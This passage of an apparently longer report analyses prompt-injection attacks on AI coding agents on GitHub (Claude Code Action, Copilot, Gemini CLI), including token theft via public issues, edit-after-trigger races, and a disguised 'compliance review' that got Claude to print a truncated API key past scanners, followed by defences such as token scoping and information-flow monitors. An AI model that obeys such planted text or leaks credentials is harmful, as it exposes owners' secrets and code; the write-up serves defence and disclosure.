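While studying the bypass, RyotaK found a configuration that made it unnecessary. The triage workflow in the `claude-code` repository set `allowed_non_write_users` to `*`, which let any account start it. The example triage workflow that Anthropic published for other projects had the same setting, and many repositories copied it.

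Anthropic's documentation called the setting a significant security risk, suitable only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. RyotaK raised three objections even to that use. Permission to write to issues also allows editing or deleting other people's issues. The job needs an Anthropic API key, which is itself a secret. The action also posted a summary of its work on the public page of each run, so Claude could leak data there without permission to post anywhere else.

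RyotaK then combined the triage workflow with the standard `@claude` workflow, which only trusted users could start. An attacker files an issue that leads Claude to print the triage job's GitHub token in the public summary. That token can edit issues, so when a trusted user opens an issue that mentions `@claude`, the attacker can use it to change the issue before Claude reads it. The action's permission check passes because a trusted user opened the issue, and Claude then follows the attacker's instructions.

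The standard workflow declared only read access to code, issues and pull requests, so a maintainer reading the file might have thought it harmless. But the workflow could also request the signed statement of identity, which was enough to get the app's write token through the exchange.

This chain is harder to carry out than the bypass. The stolen token is short-lived and belongs to a single job, and Anthropic's triage job had a limit of five minutes. The attacker would need a working token in the few seconds between a trusted user mentioning Claude and Claude reading the issue. Filing more issues would produce more tokens, but RyotaK does not explain how an attacker would get the timing right.

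#### Fixes, severity and reward

RyotaK reported the app bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding tag mode's check for a human account to agent mode. The report on the open workflow followed on 17 January. It led to several rounds of fixes and new bypasses between February and April, and Anthropic had fixed the reported vulnerabilities by version 1.0.94.

| Weakness | Anthropic's change |
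|---|---|
| Any GitHub App could start agent mode | Require a human account by default |
| The public run summary could contain secrets | Turn the summary off by default |
| A command for viewing issues accepted full web addresses, which could carry a secret to an outside server | Accept only an issue number |
| Commands that Claude ran could read the workflow's secrets | Remove the secrets from the environment of those commands |
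| An attacker could edit a trusted user's issue after the trigger | Ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger |

Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities, which offered a route into its own code, 7.8 out of 10 ("high") under CVSS 4.0. It paid RyotaK $3,800 and a further $1,000 for the bypasses. RyotaK argued that researchers have too little incentive to study such supply-chain flaws.

Microsoft (2026) reported on 5 June that one of the fixes was incomplete. The fix kept secrets from the commands Claude ran but not from its separate tool for reading files, which could still open the file with the environment variables and read the Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code.

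Updating the action doesn't make a copied workflow safe, because the setting that lets anyone start the agent is in the project's own workflow file. The Hacker News (2026) advised maintainers in June to look for workflows that outsiders or bots can start, and to remove any secrets and tools they don't need. Attackers had already exploited a similar configuration at Cline, a coding assistant, in February. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 other ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, recommends against the setting even with narrow permissions.

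Anthropic still lets a project allow either all bots or only those it names to start the action. In March 2026, Anthropic added a warning that allowing all bots on a public repository may let outside apps start the action with prompts they control.

### Text that changes after the check

RyotaK's last step relied on a short delay between the action checking the starter's permissions and reading the issue. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it matters on GitHub because so much text stays editable. According to GitHub, even the lowest role lets people edit their own comments.

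#### Editing an issue after its assignment to Copilot

GitHub opened its Copilot agent to the public on 19 May 2025. Two days later, the security researcher adnanthekhan reported in *Copilot or Coconspirator* an attack that exploits the short time between when someone assigns an issue to the agent and when the agent reads it. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the same flaw a few days later.

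The attacker files a harmless feature request and waits for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. The attacker then immediately edits the description, and Copilot reads the new version. Afterward the attacker restores the original text and deletes the record of the edit, all within seconds. A maintainer who inspected the raw text before assigning the issue would find nothing wrong with it, so a better display of hidden text would not help.

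In the test, the edited issue contained a request for a new file about human-friendly development practices. The address of a reference link also contained instructions for Copilot to add a workflow that passed the repository's secrets to a program the attacker controlled. GitHub required a maintainer's approval before any workflow that Copilot triggered could run. But the attacker could trigger the new workflow without approval by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch from another account.

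GitHub closed this way of triggering the workflow within two days, closed the editing gap in July 2025, and paid a bounty for a flaw it rated high severity. According to adnanthekhan, the attack in a second, undisclosed report about the same general behaviour still worked on 2 December 2025. GitHub now sends the agent the comments that exist when someone assigns the issue and ignores later ones.

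#### Moving the cut-off in Anthropic's action

The security researcher John Stawinski published an earlier finding about the gap between check and use in February 2026. Anthropic fixed a small gap of this kind in its *Claude Code Action*. According to its change history, the action used to fetch an issue's title after the run had started, so someone could have changed the title after the trigger fired. The action now takes the title from the event record that GitHub sends when the trigger fires.

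The action discards comments written or edited after the trigger. This cut-off works only if the action has the correct trigger time. In August 2026, Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* showed that a less trusted person could move the cut-off. Jha's firm, CodeAnt AI, sells security testing.

The flaw affected runs that start when a maintainer puts a label on an issue. To find the time of the trigger, the action searched the issue's history for the most recent use of that label, without checking who had applied it. A collaborator with the triage role can't start a run but can apply and remove labels. In Jha's test, the events were as follows:

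| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:01 | A maintainer applies the `claude` label, which authorises the run |
| 10:02 | A triage collaborator posts a comment |
| 10:03 | The collaborator removes the label and applies it again |

The action took 10:03 as the trigger time and passed the comment to the model. When the collaborator applied a different label instead, the cut-off stayed at 10:01 and the action discarded the comment.

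Jha's comment contained no instructions. The maintainer's task told the agent to copy the latest approval value from the discussion into a file and push the change, and the comment supplied a false value. Even a model that ignored all instructions from strangers would have copied it. This is evidence that the problem is in the action's code, but it shows little about how likely real harm is, because Jha wrote the task to depend on the comment and used a simulated model service, a local repository and dummy credentials. The attack also requires a colleague with the triage role and has to happen before the run looks up the label's history.

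Anthropic confirmed the problem on 13 August and rated it 7.5, also in the high band. As of 24 August, Jha knew of no confirmed fix. Jha's preferred fix is to identify the exact event that started the run and use its time throughout. Checking that the same person applied the label would help, but Jha considers this incomplete because one person can apply a label twice.

#### Locking the issue

GitHub's *Triggers* describes an optional setting in GitHub Agentic Workflows that locks an issue when the workflow starts, to prevent changes during the run, and unlocks it at the end. Locking removes the need to reconstruct which comments came first, but it also stops honest reporters from adding details while the agent works.

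The issue isn't locked until the job that applies the lock starts, so an attacker who edits it quickly enough after the triggering event could still change what the agent reads. GitHub can't lock pull requests in this way, and the workflow skips them without a warning, so a maintainer who turns the setting on for both issues and pull requests may wrongly believe that it protects both.

### The rules that vendors document

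GitHub and Anthropic mostly agree on who may start their agents. Both require write access by default, though a project can choose to allow exceptions. Their rules on whose text the agent then reads differ much more.

| Agent | Who can start a run | Whose text reaches the model | Changes after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent, started by a person | Users with write access | The issue's title and description, whoever wrote them; comments only by users with write access | Ignores later comments on an assigned issue |
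| Copilot automations | A schedule, or events by users with write access; the creator can admit others | Text from the event can enter the prompt, including outsiders' text if the creator admits them | No rule in GitHub's overview |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Administrators, maintainers and users with write access; schedules skip the check | On public repositories, trusted authors by default; on private ones, everyone | Optional lock for issues but not pull requests |
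| Claude Code Action | Users with write access; others and bots only if the project admits them | All authors, after removal of hidden text, unless the project names whose comments to pass on | Ignores text edited after the trigger, apart from the flaw that Jha reported |

Of the four, only GitHub Agentic Workflows checks who wrote the issue by default. If a maintainer with write access starts such a workflow on a stranger's issue in a public repository, the check withholds the issue from the agent. If the same maintainer starts Copilot cloud agent on that issue, the agent receives the stranger's description.

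The filter in Agentic Workflows also covers text that the agent fetches later. GitHub Next says that a monitor between the agent and GitHub checks each tool response and removes items by authors below the required level. This avoids a gap that may have let the hidden comment reach Copilot.

Claude Code Action lets a project choose which users' comments Claude reads, a setting Anthropic describes as a way to reduce exposure on public repositories. Anthropic also recommends that maintainers read the raw content of all outside contributions before Claude processes them, and warns that new ways around the action's removal of hidden text may emerge. Reading contributions first is sound advice when a maintainer starts the workflow, but nobody can follow it when the agent starts as soon as an issue arrives.

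The table lists defaults, which projects often change. GitHub also lets the author of an agentic workflow list bots that can start it regardless of their role. Anthropic's experience with bots is a reason to keep that list short.

### What strict rules cost

A project could require that a trusted person start every run and that the agent read only text by trusted people. This restricts an agent that changes code very little, because a maintainer can restate a good suggestion in their own words and assign that instead. A triage agent, however, would no longer serve its purpose. If a project receives 300 issues a month and 240 come from outside accounts, the agent would sort only the 60 from trusted people, who need the least help with sorting.

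GitHub's guide for maintainers recommends two kinds of agent. A triage agent called Repo Assist reads issues from less trusted authors but can only label and comment on them. Agents that change code read only trusted text and wait for Repo Assist to sort the issue first.

However, the guide is unclear about how much Repo Assist reads. It says the agent sees all incoming content, including content from untrusted users, but sets its filter to "unapproved". According to the guide's list, this level admits past and first-time contributors, while people with no earlier relationship to the project fall under the lowest level, "none". Someone who first contacts a project by filing a bug report may well be in that last group. The guide recommends "none" only for tasks that make no direct changes on GitHub, such as spam detection and analytics, so the recommendation does not cover applying labels.

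An optional feature also lets maintainers approve individual issues and comments. A thumbs-up or heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises the item to the trusted level, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". As with an assignment, a person has to look at each issue before the agent reads it, which is the work the triage agent was supposed to save. The guide doesn't say whether an issue keeps its approval if its author edits it afterwards. If the approval remains, the attack that adnanthekhan described would work here too.

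Using one agent's output to start another can also hide who wrote a piece of text. The guide lists recognised bots, including `github-actions`, as trusted authors. Suppose a triage agent quotes a stranger's issue in a comment and the workflow posts it as `github-actions`. Going by the guide's list, the filter would treat the stranger's words as trusted, and an agent that changes code could read them. A project can avoid this by having its triage agent apply labels from a fixed list and write no free text.

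A schedule like Apache's is a less demanding compromise. It gives maintainers up to a day, or a weekend, to notice and close a suspicious issue before the agent reads it, and it keeps an attacker from quickly testing one wording after another. But new reports wait longer, and a malicious issue that looks ordinary will still be there when the agent starts. Rate limits can also cause delays. With a cap of five runs an hour, anyone who files five junk issues can hold up the real ones.

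GitHub and RyotaK disagree about whether strangers should be able to start an agent. GitHub lets a triage agent read strangers' issues but limits what it can do. RyotaK's experience with Claude Code Action suggests that such limits often fail. Some of RyotaK's objections apply less to GitHub's design, in which the agent has no token that can edit issues. But Noma's agent had only read access and still published a private file. Anthropic's example triage workflow, which needs few permissions on GitHub, still passes an API key to the job that reads the stranger's issue.

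## What the token can reach and where it is kept

A hijacked agent can do no more than its credentials allow, and the owner chooses most of those credentials before a stranger posts an issue or comment. Tokens differ in whose authority they carry, which repositories they cover, what they permit and how long they last. Where the owner keeps the token also matters, because an agent that can read it can leak it.

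### Kinds of token

A user creates a personal access token in GitHub's settings and pastes it into a program. The older kind, which GitHub calls classic, acts as the user within broad categories of permission, called scopes, that the user selects. The scope for private code, `repo`, allows reading and writing wherever the user can, including in an employer's or a client's repositories. The user can't narrow it to one project or to reading only. A classic token can last indefinitely, although GitHub deletes it after a year without use.

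A fine-grained personal access token also acts as the user, but it covers the repositories of a single owner, either the user or one organisation. The user can pick individual repositories and set separate permissions for resources such as code, issues and pull requests. Every such token can also read all public repositories, so an agent that holds one can read strangers' issues in any of them. An organisation can require an administrator to approve the token and can cap its lifetime. A developer who doesn't want to wait may use a classic token instead, if the organisation allows it.

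With the hosted GitHub MCP server, the user can sign in and authorise the assistant on a GitHub page without creating a token. Signing in still produces a token, which the assistant stores and sends with its requests. GitHub's post *Onboarding your AI peer programmer* (July 2025) included a link about the hosted server with the words "no tokens required", but this is true only of tokens the user would have to create.

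What this token can reach depends on how the assistant's maker registered the program with GitHub. An OAuth app, the older type, gets a token with the same broad scopes as a classic personal token, and that token works until someone revokes it or it goes unused for a year. A GitHub App's token works only on repositories that both the user and the app can access. It normally expires after eight hours, but the program can renew it without asking the user.

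An app installation token lets its holder act as the app. The owner who installs the app gives it access to all repositories or selected ones and accepts the permissions it requests. Each token expires after an hour, but the app can obtain new ones for as long as it stays installed. The app can also request a token for only some of its repositories. The token in the exchange that GMO Flatt Security exploited covered a single repository.

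GitHub creates a temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for each job in a workflow and cancels it when the job ends. The token can access only the repository that contains the workflow, and the workflow file can set its permissions. When a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub normally makes this token read-only and withholds the project's other secrets.

| Token | Whose authority | Repositories | What it permits | Lifetime |
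|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | The user's | All that the user can access | Broad scopes | Until the date the user sets, or no limit |
| Fine-grained personal token | The user's | Chosen ones of a single owner, plus reading public ones | Separate permissions for code, issues and so on | Until the date the user sets, within any cap |
| Sign-in to an OAuth app | The user's | All that the user can access, unless an organisation blocks the app | Broad scopes | Until someone revokes it |
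| Sign-in to a GitHub App | The user's, within the app's permissions | Those that both can access | What both may do | Usually eight hours, renewable |
| App installation token | The app's | Those the owner chose, or fewer | The app's permissions, or fewer | One hour, renewable |
| Workflow token | The workflow's | The workflow's own | What the workflow file or the project's settings allow | Until the job ends |

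Some programs refuse the broadest kind of token. GitHub documents that Copilot CLI, its command-line assistant, doesn't accept classic personal tokens and accepts a fine-grained one only if the user's personal account owns it. Such a token doesn't cover an organisation's private repositories, so a developer who works on those has a reason to sign in instead, which is the default method. Signing in produces an OAuth token, so refusing classic tokens doesn't by itself keep the assistant's access narrow.

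### One hijack with four tokens

Suppose a developer works for the organisation with 6 public and 14 private repositories, and also has access to a client's private code. A stranger files an issue in one of the public repositories, `website`, telling the agent to publish any private material it can find and to add harmful code. In this example, the model obeys, nobody refuses a tool call, and the agent has no other credentials.

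| Token | Worst result |
|---|---|
| Classic personal token with the `repo` scope | The agent publishes files from all 14 private repositories and from the client's, and changes code wherever the developer can |
| Fine-grained token for `website`, with write access to code and pull requests | No private repository leaks, but the agent adds harmful code to `website` and may expose secrets that its existing workflows use |
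| App installation token for `website`, with write access to code and workflow files | The agent adds a workflow that sends the project's stored secrets to the attacker |
| Workflow token for `website` that can read code and write to issues | The agent rewrites or closes other people's issues |

The app token covers a single repository and lasts an hour, but an agent holding it can cause damage outside GitHub. Projects often store passwords for cloud services and package registries as workflow secrets, and a new workflow can request them by name. With the fine-grained token in this example, the agent can't change workflow files, but it can still change a build script that an existing workflow runs and obtain any secret the workflow passes to that script.

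Rules that protect the main branch can prevent some of this. If GitHub requires another person's approval before a merge, the agent can only propose the harmful code. However, the rules may not cover workflows that run on other branches.

Token expiry offers little protection in these cases, because an agent needs only seconds to copy a file or push a change. Renewing a broad token every week does little for an owner whose agent reads strangers' issues every day.

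The workflow token limits the damage most only if the agent can reach no other credential. In Noma's test, a separate personal token gave the agent access to the private repository. GitHub lists the features of its Agentic Workflows that need an extra credential of this kind, including reading several repositories, writing to another repository, assigning work to Copilot and starting automated tests on the agent's pull requests.

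To prevent endless loops, GitHub doesn't start new workflows in response to most events caused by a workflow's own token. An owner who wants tests to run on the agent's changes therefore has to add a personal access token or a GitHub App. An app is usually safer because its tokens last an hour and the owner can install it on one repository without giving it a person's wider access.

### Reading the credential itself

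In these examples the agent uses the token through its tools. If the agent can also read the token itself, it can post the token publicly, and the attacker can then use it directly.

An attacker who steals an agent's token isn't bound by the limits the owner placed on the agent. Suppose the owner gives an assistant a classic token but offers it only tools that read issues. If the agent is hijacked, it can't push code because it has no tool for that. An attacker with the token can push code from another computer, without confirmation prompts and without having to persuade a model. A stolen workflow token stops working when the job ends, but a classic token without an expiry date works until somebody notices the theft and revokes it.

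Other credentials on the same machine may be as valuable. An API key for a model provider lets a thief run models at the owner's expense, though it doesn't give access to the repository. Microsoft also lists cloud credentials and package publishing tokens among the secrets a runner may hold. With a publishing token, an attacker could release a harmful version of a package without changing the project's code.

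#### Where agents keep credentials

A runner usually keeps secrets in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. An agent with a shell or a file-reading tool may be able to read them from Linux's process files, as in RyotaK's attack. These often include the process files of other programs that the same user runs.

On a developer's machine, the token for a local tool server is often stored in a plain-text configuration file. Copilot CLI instead stores its sign-in token in the operating system's keychain by default, according to GitHub. A keychain encrypts its contents on disk, so an agent can't get the token by opening a file. However, an agent with a shell runs commands as the user, and some keychains release secrets to such commands without prompting the user.

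Owners can't delete every secret, because the agent program needs a key to call its model. This led to a gap that Microsoft found in Claude Code, where shell commands ran in a separate, restricted process but the file-reading tool ran inside the main program, which still had the key.

Microsoft's team tested this in its own workflow. It planted text that presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to omit the first characters of the key, because the team expected Claude to refuse to print a complete one. The shortened key also got past GitHub's scanner, which looks for known patterns. An attacker could restore the missing characters because they are the same in every such key. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic closed it six days later. The attack worked, but Microsoft gave no success rate. An hour of automated probing had found nothing, and the team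 succeeded only after giving an AI model the program's code to study.

Anthropic turns on the protection for shell commands automatically when people without write access can start the action. A stranger's text can also reach a run that a maintainer starts, so owners of these workflows should check whether the setting is on.

Microsoft advises owners to use a separate key for each workflow and environment and to watch for requests from unfamiliar addresses. With separate keys, the owner can cancel a stolen one without stopping other work and can identify which workflow lost it from the provider's records. These measures don't prevent theft, but they shorten the time a stolen key is useful.

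### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 Aonan Guan published a set of attacks that made three agents reveal their credentials on GitHub. According to SecurityWeek, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him. Guan called the method "Comment and Control", after command and control, the security term for the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. In these attacks the channel was GitHub. The attacker wrote a title or comment, and the agent wrote the secrets back in a comment or commit. The attacks used no outside server, so a firewall that allowed GitHub traffic would not have stopped them.

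#### Claude Code Security Review

According to ThreatCluster's copy of Guan's post, an Anthropic workflow step that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, started Claude without limiting its tools, and passed on every environment variable. Guan wrote a title that appeared to end the intended prompt and then told Claude to list the running processes with their environments. Claude returned the list, which contained the Anthropic API key and the workflow's token, as a "security finding", and the workflow posted it on the pull request.

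The same output also appeared in the run's log. Guan considers the log a better outlet for an attacker, since few maintainers read it and the pull request would show nothing unusual.

This attack works only if a project gives secrets to runs started by outsiders. GitHub doesn't do this by default for pull requests from forks, as Guan acknowledges, but he notes that some projects do, for example with the `pull_request_target` trigger. He tested the attack on a repository set up for the purpose and doesn't say how many projects are exposed.

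Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100, but paid RyotaK $4,800 for flaws it rated 7.8. It told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then blocked `ps`, the command he had used to list processes, and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objected that other commands can read the same information from Linux's process files. He recommends listing the permitted tools instead of the forbidden ones, so that commands nobody thought of stay blocked.

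#### Gemini CLI Action

Google's Gemini CLI Action puts an issue's title, description and comments into the agent's prompt. The researchers put an instruction in the title, then added increasingly forceful comments. The agent then posted its Gemini API key publicly on the issue. Google paid $1,337. Guan describes no fix by Google in the copy of his post.

#### Copilot cloud agent

Guan attacked GitHub's agent with the hidden comment described earlier, so a maintainer first had to assign the issue to the agent. GitHub had added an environment filter, a secret scan and a firewall to protect the agent's credentials. Guan got past all three because the filter missed some process, the scan missed some format and the firewall allowed some destination. The agent then sent the secrets out in an ordinary pull request, which it was allowed to open.

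The file contained 158 kilobytes of encoded output. Guan found four credentials in the GitHub MCP server's process: the workflow's token, a token for Copilot's own service, a one-time value for the job, and a value labelled as a personal access token. The last may have been the workflow's token again, because the server requires its token to be supplied under that name, whatever type of token it is.

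| Agent | What the attacker wrote | Secrets that came out | Outlet | Bounty | Vendor's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request title | Anthropic API key, workflow token | A comment on the pull request, and the log | $100 | Blocked one command and revised the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue title and comments | Gemini API key | A public post on the issue | $1,337 | None described by Guan |
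| Copilot cloud agent | A hidden comment in an issue | Workflow token, Copilot token, two others | A file in a pull request | $500 | None yet; GitHub was looking for ways to restrict the exposure |

#### What the attacks had in common

Only the attack on Anthropic's action used a pull request title, though some accounts merge the three attacks into one. *Comment and Control* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, claims that a single pull request title hijacked all three agents at once. The agents did share a design weakness. Each processed a stranger's text on the machine that held its secrets, and had a permitted way to publish what it found.

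Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major agents. Rein Daelman of Aikido Security, which sells security tools for developers, had described much the same pattern earlier. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman names Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex among the affected agents and claims that Aikido identified the pattern first. He also reports that Google's own Gemini CLI repository was vulnerable and that Google patched it within four days. Daelman says the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but having a vulnerable workflow doesn't mean a company was attacked.

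The post on Codex argues that OpenAI's agent avoided the flaw through its proxy, a separate program that holds the API key. The agent sends its model requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. If the agent can't read the proxy's memory or files, it can't reveal the key even if fully hijacked, so the protection doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

But the proxy protects only the credentials behind it. If the same job also gives the agent a token for the repository, the agent can still use or reveal that token. Guan's post does not report a test of Codex, so Codex's absence from his list is not evidence that it would have resisted the attack.

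### Novee's findings and the CVE records

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security testing company Novee Security, presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which ran the agents in their default configurations. This is stronger evidence than a test on a repository the researcher set up, because the vendors chose the settings themselves.

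According to SC Media, hidden instructions in a public issue could make Claude Code run commands on the workflow's machine, which could expose the workflow's tokens and let an attacker change the repository. A later flaw let the agent leak data through Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* lists persistent prompt injection for Codex, in which planted instructions stay in place and affect later work. The article reports that all three vendors released mitigations.

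The CVE records cover less than the press accounts suggest. eSecurity Planet discusses CVE-2026-54316 alongside the risk of attackers running commands and stealing credentials through Claude Code, but MITRE's record of the flaw, *Claude Code* (2026), describes only the leak through Hugging Face. The record rates the flaw 6.0 (medium) and lists no effect on system integrity.

Claude Code had approved the whole Hugging Face site in advance for its web-fetching tool, so it fetched files there without asking the user, even if the project's own list of allowed tools should have prevented this. An attacker could publish files on the site, plant text telling Claude which ones to fetch, and read the leaked data from Hugging Face's download counts. As with CamoLeak, the data was encoded in which of the prepared addresses were fetched, and the destination was a trusted site where strangers could publish.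 The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163.

MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes a more severe flaw in Google's tool, which is exploited through a malicious settings file rather than an issue. The file, placed in the project folder, could make Gemini CLI run commands on the machine before its sandbox started. An outsider might supply it in a pull request whose code the workflow downloads. Training the model to ignore injected instructions wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't require the model to obey anything. MITRE credits Meged and another researcher, Devansh Batham, with reporting the flaw.

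The advisory behind this record also covers a second weakness, which is more relevant to attacks through issues. Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, a copy of the advisory, includes ways to bypass the list of tools that a project allows. Google rated the two weaknesses together 10.0, the highest possible score. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives a score of 7.8 under the older version 3 of the scale. Neither score measures how easily a stranger's issue could hijack the agent.

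MITRE published the two records on 23 and 24 June 2026, about six weeks before the talk. Both name fixed versions, and neither concerns Codex. In assessments attached to the records, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of either flaw at the time.

### How vendors have narrowed access since May 2025

Some controls that could have limited the Pac-Man leak already existed. GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens in October 2022 and declared them generally available in March 2025, two months before Invariant Labs published its findings. In February 2023, GitHub also made workflow tokens read-only by default in new personal repositories and organisations.

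From its public launch on 19 May 2025, a week before the Pac-Man report, Copilot cloud agent could push only to its own branch. This limit keeps a hijacked agent from changing the main branch directly, but it doesn't prevent leaks on a public project, where anyone can read the agent's branch. The secrets in Guan's case leaked through a pull request from that branch.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, in preview from February 2026, went further by using the read-only defaults and separate writing job described earlier. According to GitHub's March account of the design, the model's key and the GitHub token are also kept out of the agent's container, and separate components make the authenticated requests. GitHub based the design on what a hijacked agent could do in general, not on a particular reported attack.

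Anthropic and Google made most of their changes after researchers reported specific attacks.

| Change | Date | Link to a reported attack |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent pushes only to its own branch | 19 May 2025, at launch | None; it predates the Pac-Man report |
| Agentic Workflows reads only its own repository by default, and a separate job writes | February 2026, in preview | General threat, not a named attack |
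| Claude Code Security Review blocks the command that lists processes | By 15 April 2026 | Response to Guan's report |
| Claude Code Action removes secrets from the environment of shell commands | Between January and April 2026 | Response to RyotaK's reports |
| Claude Code's file-reading tool refuses sensitive process files | 5 May 2026 | Response to Microsoft's report |
| Gemini CLI stops trusting the project folder automatically in unattended runs | By 24 June 2026 | Credit to Meged and Batham in the CVE record |

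Google's change shows why vendors hesitate to tighten defaults. Earlier versions automatically loaded settings from the project folder in unattended runs, and some workflows depended on this. Corgea reproduces Google's warning that the update could break them. An owner whose workflow breaks may restore the old behaviour without asking why Google changed it.

Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse the access it has. Noma's agent didn't need to see its token to publish a private file, because its GitHub tools made the requests. An owner therefore needs to hide the token so that an attacker can't use it elsewhere, and also limit its permissions to restrict what the agent can do during the run.

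These changes mainly help owners who run agents in workflows or use Copilot cloud agent. A developer who connects a desktop assistant to the GitHub MCP server still decides how much access to give the token. The responses GitHub announced to the leak through that server addressed the content passing through it, not the token's access.

Such a developer could create a separate fine-grained token for every project, but 20 repositories with a 90-day limit on each token would mean about 80 renewals a year. Two tokens, one for the 6 public repositories and one for the 14 private ones, would be enough to stop a repeat of the Pac-Man leak if the agent never holds both in the same session. The agent can't read private code with the public token. If it holds the private token, it can still read a hostile issue on a public project and damage private code, but it has no permission to post what it finds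 to the organisation's public repositories.

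## Rules on what may flow where, and what the agent may publish

Using separate tokens for the two sets of repositories prevents a repeat of the Pac-Man leak, but it also rules out any task that needs both sets. An owner can instead keep a broad token and restrict the order of the agent's actions, the places its data may go and the text it may publish. Ordinary software between the model and the hosting service enforces these rules, so they still apply when the model follows instructions in a hostile issue.

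### One repository per session

The rule that Invariant Labs proposed in May 2025 compares pairs of tool calls. The assistant sends its calls through a proxy, a program that inspects each one before passing it to the server. If *a* is any earlier call in the session and *b* is the new one, the proxy refuses *b* when both of these hold:

- *a* and *b* both use tools on a list of repository actions
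- owner(*a*) ≠ owner(*b*), or repo(*a*) ≠ repo(*b*)

The rule has to compare owners as well as names because a fork usually keeps the name of the original project. The table applies the rule to the Pac-Man run. The search in the second row is an assumption, since the agent needed some way to find the owner's other projects.

| Call | Repository named in the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` | `ukend0464/pacman` | Passes, as the first call |
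| `search_repositories` | None | Passes, because there is no name to compare |
| `get_file_contents` | A private repository | Refused, because the name differs from `pacman` |
| `create_pull_request` | `ukend0464/pacman` | Passes, but the agent has no private files to publish |

The rule blocks the first private read, so the owner's salary and travel plans stay private. It may not protect the names of the private projects. If the search returned those names, the agent could still put "Jupiter Star" in a pull request to the game's repository.

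Search calls are therefore the rule's most serious gap. GitHub's server has separate tools for searching issues, pull requests and code. A search across the whole account need not name a repository, but its results can include text from private issues. A proxy could close the gap by checking the repository named in each result instead of the one named in the call. It would then have to inspect what the server returns, which Invariant Labs' published condition doesn't do.

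The rule also blocks legitimate work. A contributor who fixes a bug in someone else's project pushes the change to their own fork and then opens a pull request on the original. The two calls name different owners, so the proxy blocks the pull request even though both repositories are public. Teams also use agents for changes that cover several repositories. When GitHub (2026) opened Agentic Workflows to a public preview on 11 June, it quoted a customer, Alex Devka of the car retailer Carvana, who praised this use. Invariant Labs wrote that its rule keeps full functionality within authorised boundaries, but gave no figures for how many tasks fail.

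A leak can also happen within one repository. GitHub's optional `code_security` and `secret_protection` tool groups cover security alerts, which outsiders can't read even on a public project. A hostile issue could get the agent to read an alert about an unfixed flaw and describe it in a comment on the same project. The rule would allow this because every call would be to the same repository.

### Marking data by its source

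A more general approach is to record where data came from and compare that with who can read the destination. GitHub Next takes its secrecy and integrity labels, described earlier, from decentralised information flow control, an established method in computer security. Each label is a set of tags, and a small program called a reference monitor compares the sets before each read or write.

| Action | Secrecy check | Integrity check |
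|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent must hold every tag on the data | The data must hold every tag the agent requires |
| Write | The destination must hold every tag on the agent | The agent must hold every tag on the destination |

In the Pac-Man run, a file from a private project would carry that project's tag. An agent without the tag couldn't read the file. An agent with the tag could read it but couldn't open a pull request on the public game, because a public page carries no secrecy tags. In both cases the monitor blocks the leak, whether the agent found the file by name or through a search. The rules don't block the contributor with a fork, since both repositories are public.

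The integrity tags cover harm that involves no private data. If an agent accepts text from strangers, it can't also hold the tag for approved content, so the monitor would block it from changing approved code, though it could still comment on an issue.

The monitor compares only tags and has no GitHub-specific logic. A separate component, called a guard, assigns the tags, for example by marking a collaborator's review comment as approved. Adding another service, such as a private chat system, therefore requires a new guard but no change to the monitor. An error in a guard would defeat the rules, because the monitor accepts whatever tags it receives without checking them.

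Under these rules, an agent that may read private code can't even post "Fixed, thank you" on a public issue. Any part of the model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the monitor can't determine whether the sentence draws on the private code. Two research designs ease this restriction by keeping some data away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

#### CaMeL and FIDES

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text when the program needs them. The software that runs the program records each value's source and permitted readers, and checks this information before each call. A hostile issue can therefore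 affect a value, such as a summary, but can't add a step to the program.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees. An undefended system completed 84 per cent, so CaMeL completed about one-twelfth fewer. An earlier version of the paper reported 67 per cent for CaMeL.

The loss could be larger for work on issues. AgentDojo simulates office software, Slack, banking and travel booking, but not a code-hosting site. A request to "address" a project's issues also suits CaMeL badly, because the planning model has to write its program before the issues are read. It can plan to fetch and label each issue, but it can't plan a bug fix without knowing what the bug is.

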